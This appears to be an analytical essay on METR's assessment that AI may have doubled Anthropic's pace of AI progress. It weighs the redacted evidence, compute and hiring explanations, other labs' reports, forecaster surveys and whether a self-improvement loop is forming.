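The interval understates the uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give values from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

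METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from every developer, and it offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 would also make the later rise look more impressive.

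Overall, METR judged, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central figure. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum, so the benchmarks have become worse at measuring new progress.

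### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other companies speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

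This reason is plausible, since a method for training better models would be valuable to a competitor. But outsiders have only a benchmark trend consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's statement that the unpublished evidence supports a figure near 2. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

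Bot Mutiny lists other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and improving capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk.

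The assessment did reveal a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it had told the public. In its public August risk report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, though it could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

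The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet the threshold, capability progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

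METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### AI, hiring or more experiments

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration applies to October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip many experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

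METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

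Under Greenblatt's formula, research goes 2.1 times as fast if AI makes researchers 4 times as productive and research compute stays the same. If the company also uses 4 times as much research compute, research goes 4 times as fast. AI alone would produce little more than a third of that increase in speed.

Anthropic could probably afford such an expansion of its compute, since Todd estimated in spring 2026 that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But if it bought the compute because AI had made experiments so easy to set up, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. METR and Tadepalli may disagree partly about what "due to AI" means. Tadepalli's narrower meaning is the relevant one for a takeoff on a fixed number of chips, because the loop would have to work without extra compute.

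The answer also affects how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace of progress. Since methods are only part of progress, research on methods must have become 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and research compute matter about equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for the easier ideas running out, Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times from the Slack polls.

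That agreement is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute didn't grow unusually fast. By Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to become 5.7 times as productive to make research on methods 2.6 times as fast on its own. If Anthropic also had twice as much research compute as on its old trend, a 3.2-fold productivity gain would be enough. That is much closer to Kwa's 2.5 and to the fourfold gain that staff reported in spring.

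### What the other companies report

Anthropic published another measure in September, in a post on how to track the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and to nearly full automation by the end of that year.

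The rise in Claude's share of the work from 1 per cent to 26 per cent doesn't show how much faster research is going, because it would be the same whether Claude did that work ten times faster than people or at the same speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by the speed-up formula from earlier. The total effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead.

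Naam compared benchmarks with OpenAI's figures on how its researchers use agents. Those figures describe the jobs people choose to delegate, so they depend on habit and trust as well as on the agents' ability. They don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

Google DeepMind's report in October 2026 gave the clearest evidence against a general acceleration. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

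In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). In the interview, the term meant AI helping to build its successors. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. If better methods are getting harder to find, a company might need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same pace. AI could then be responsible for much of the progress without making it any faster than before. The situation may also have changed between October and the end of November, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the same facts more enthusiastically.

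All these companies have commercial reasons to play their progress up or down. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. The figures included a test of how much models could speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Results like these attract investors. But a company that admits its pace of progress has doubled also invites regulation, and for Anthropic, that admission would mean crossing a threshold in its own safety policy. The August risk report shows that Anthropic's public statements can be more modest than its private ones. Google DeepMind may also have reasons to sound reassuring.

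The companies' figures also measure different things over different periods, so a doubled rate on Anthropic's index and a steady rate on Google DeepMind's could both be accurate. Anthropic may have made better use of AI, or it may have started from a slower rate and caught up. METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers is consistent with one company having sped up much more than the others.

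### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute, grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

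They also gave forecasts assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters then raised their median to 18 per cent, while the experts' median barely moved, at 20.5 per cent. The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. Superforecasters gave less than half a per cent to each of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while experts gave each more than 18 per cent. The survey was a small pilot, and METR warns that its results are only suggestive.

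Nobody can score the forecast yet, but a threefold acceleration may be closer than METR's doubling suggests. METR compared recent progress with progress after March 2024, which was already faster than before. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, estimates the recent trend on Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year. If the two scales are similar, Anthropic's current pace is about 3.6 times the older one. Using METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the ratio would be about 2.6. But the survey's condition requires two years at such a pace, and its baseline includes years that Epoch AI's figure doesn't cover.

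The assessment surprised many researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was surprised by their reaction, because Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5.

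Their surprise is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it adds little to the evidence for the doubling. Cotra and other outside readers had seen only the redacted version and relied on METR's judgement for the rest.

### One step up or the start of a loop

After its pace doubles, AI progress could continue at the new speed, or the doubling could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only one change of pace, which isn't enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.

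The public models alone would fit an even simpler explanation, that scores jumped once when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and otherwise kept to the same trend. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue to rise on a steeper line. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. In that case, part of the doubling was a one-time gain from a bigger model, and the lasting acceleration is smaller.

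Keeping progress at twice its old rate would require AI's contribution or research compute to keep growing. Research at twice the speed uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for that. A steady pace would therefore mean only that the feedback loop was too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of research, not that it had stopped working.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the assessment. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and Davidson finds the evidence for this strong, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after that, for which he finds the evidence only moderate. He divides the loop into three stages:

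1. A more capable model provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he did before, since a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have produced a large increase in useful work.
2. More labour produces more research, even if compute doesn't grow faster. Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later.
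3. More research produces a more capable model. Davidson became slightly more optimistic here, because part of the recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that were unusually productive.

Tadepalli's objection matters most at the second stage. Davidson assumes that only labour sped up, not the growth of compute. If Anthropic also expanded its research compute unusually fast, the doubling is much weaker evidence that more labour can speed up progress without faster compute growth. AI's contribution would also be smaller. If AI caused half of a doubling, it made progress 1.5 times as fast, or about 2.5 per cent faster per point over 16 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop needs 15 per cent per point.

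According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. If it does, AI's effect per point could rise well above its recent average.

The most useful new evidence would be how much compute Anthropic used for experiments each quarter. Davidson's reading would be much stronger if that compute stayed on its old trend while progress doubled, and Tadepalli's would be much stronger if it grew several times faster. Anthropic could publish the figure as a ratio to earlier years without revealing any training method.

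Scores for future models would help to distinguish a step from a loop, but not immediately. If Anthropic's index keeps rising by 29 points a year, it will gain 14.5 points in the next six months. If the pace instead rises steadily to 58 points a year over the next twelve months, the index will gain about 18 points in six months and 43.5 in a year. One unusually large model could easily account for the difference of less than 4 points after six months. After a year the difference would be 14.5 points, which would be hard to miss if the benchmarks still had enough unsolved tasks to measure it.
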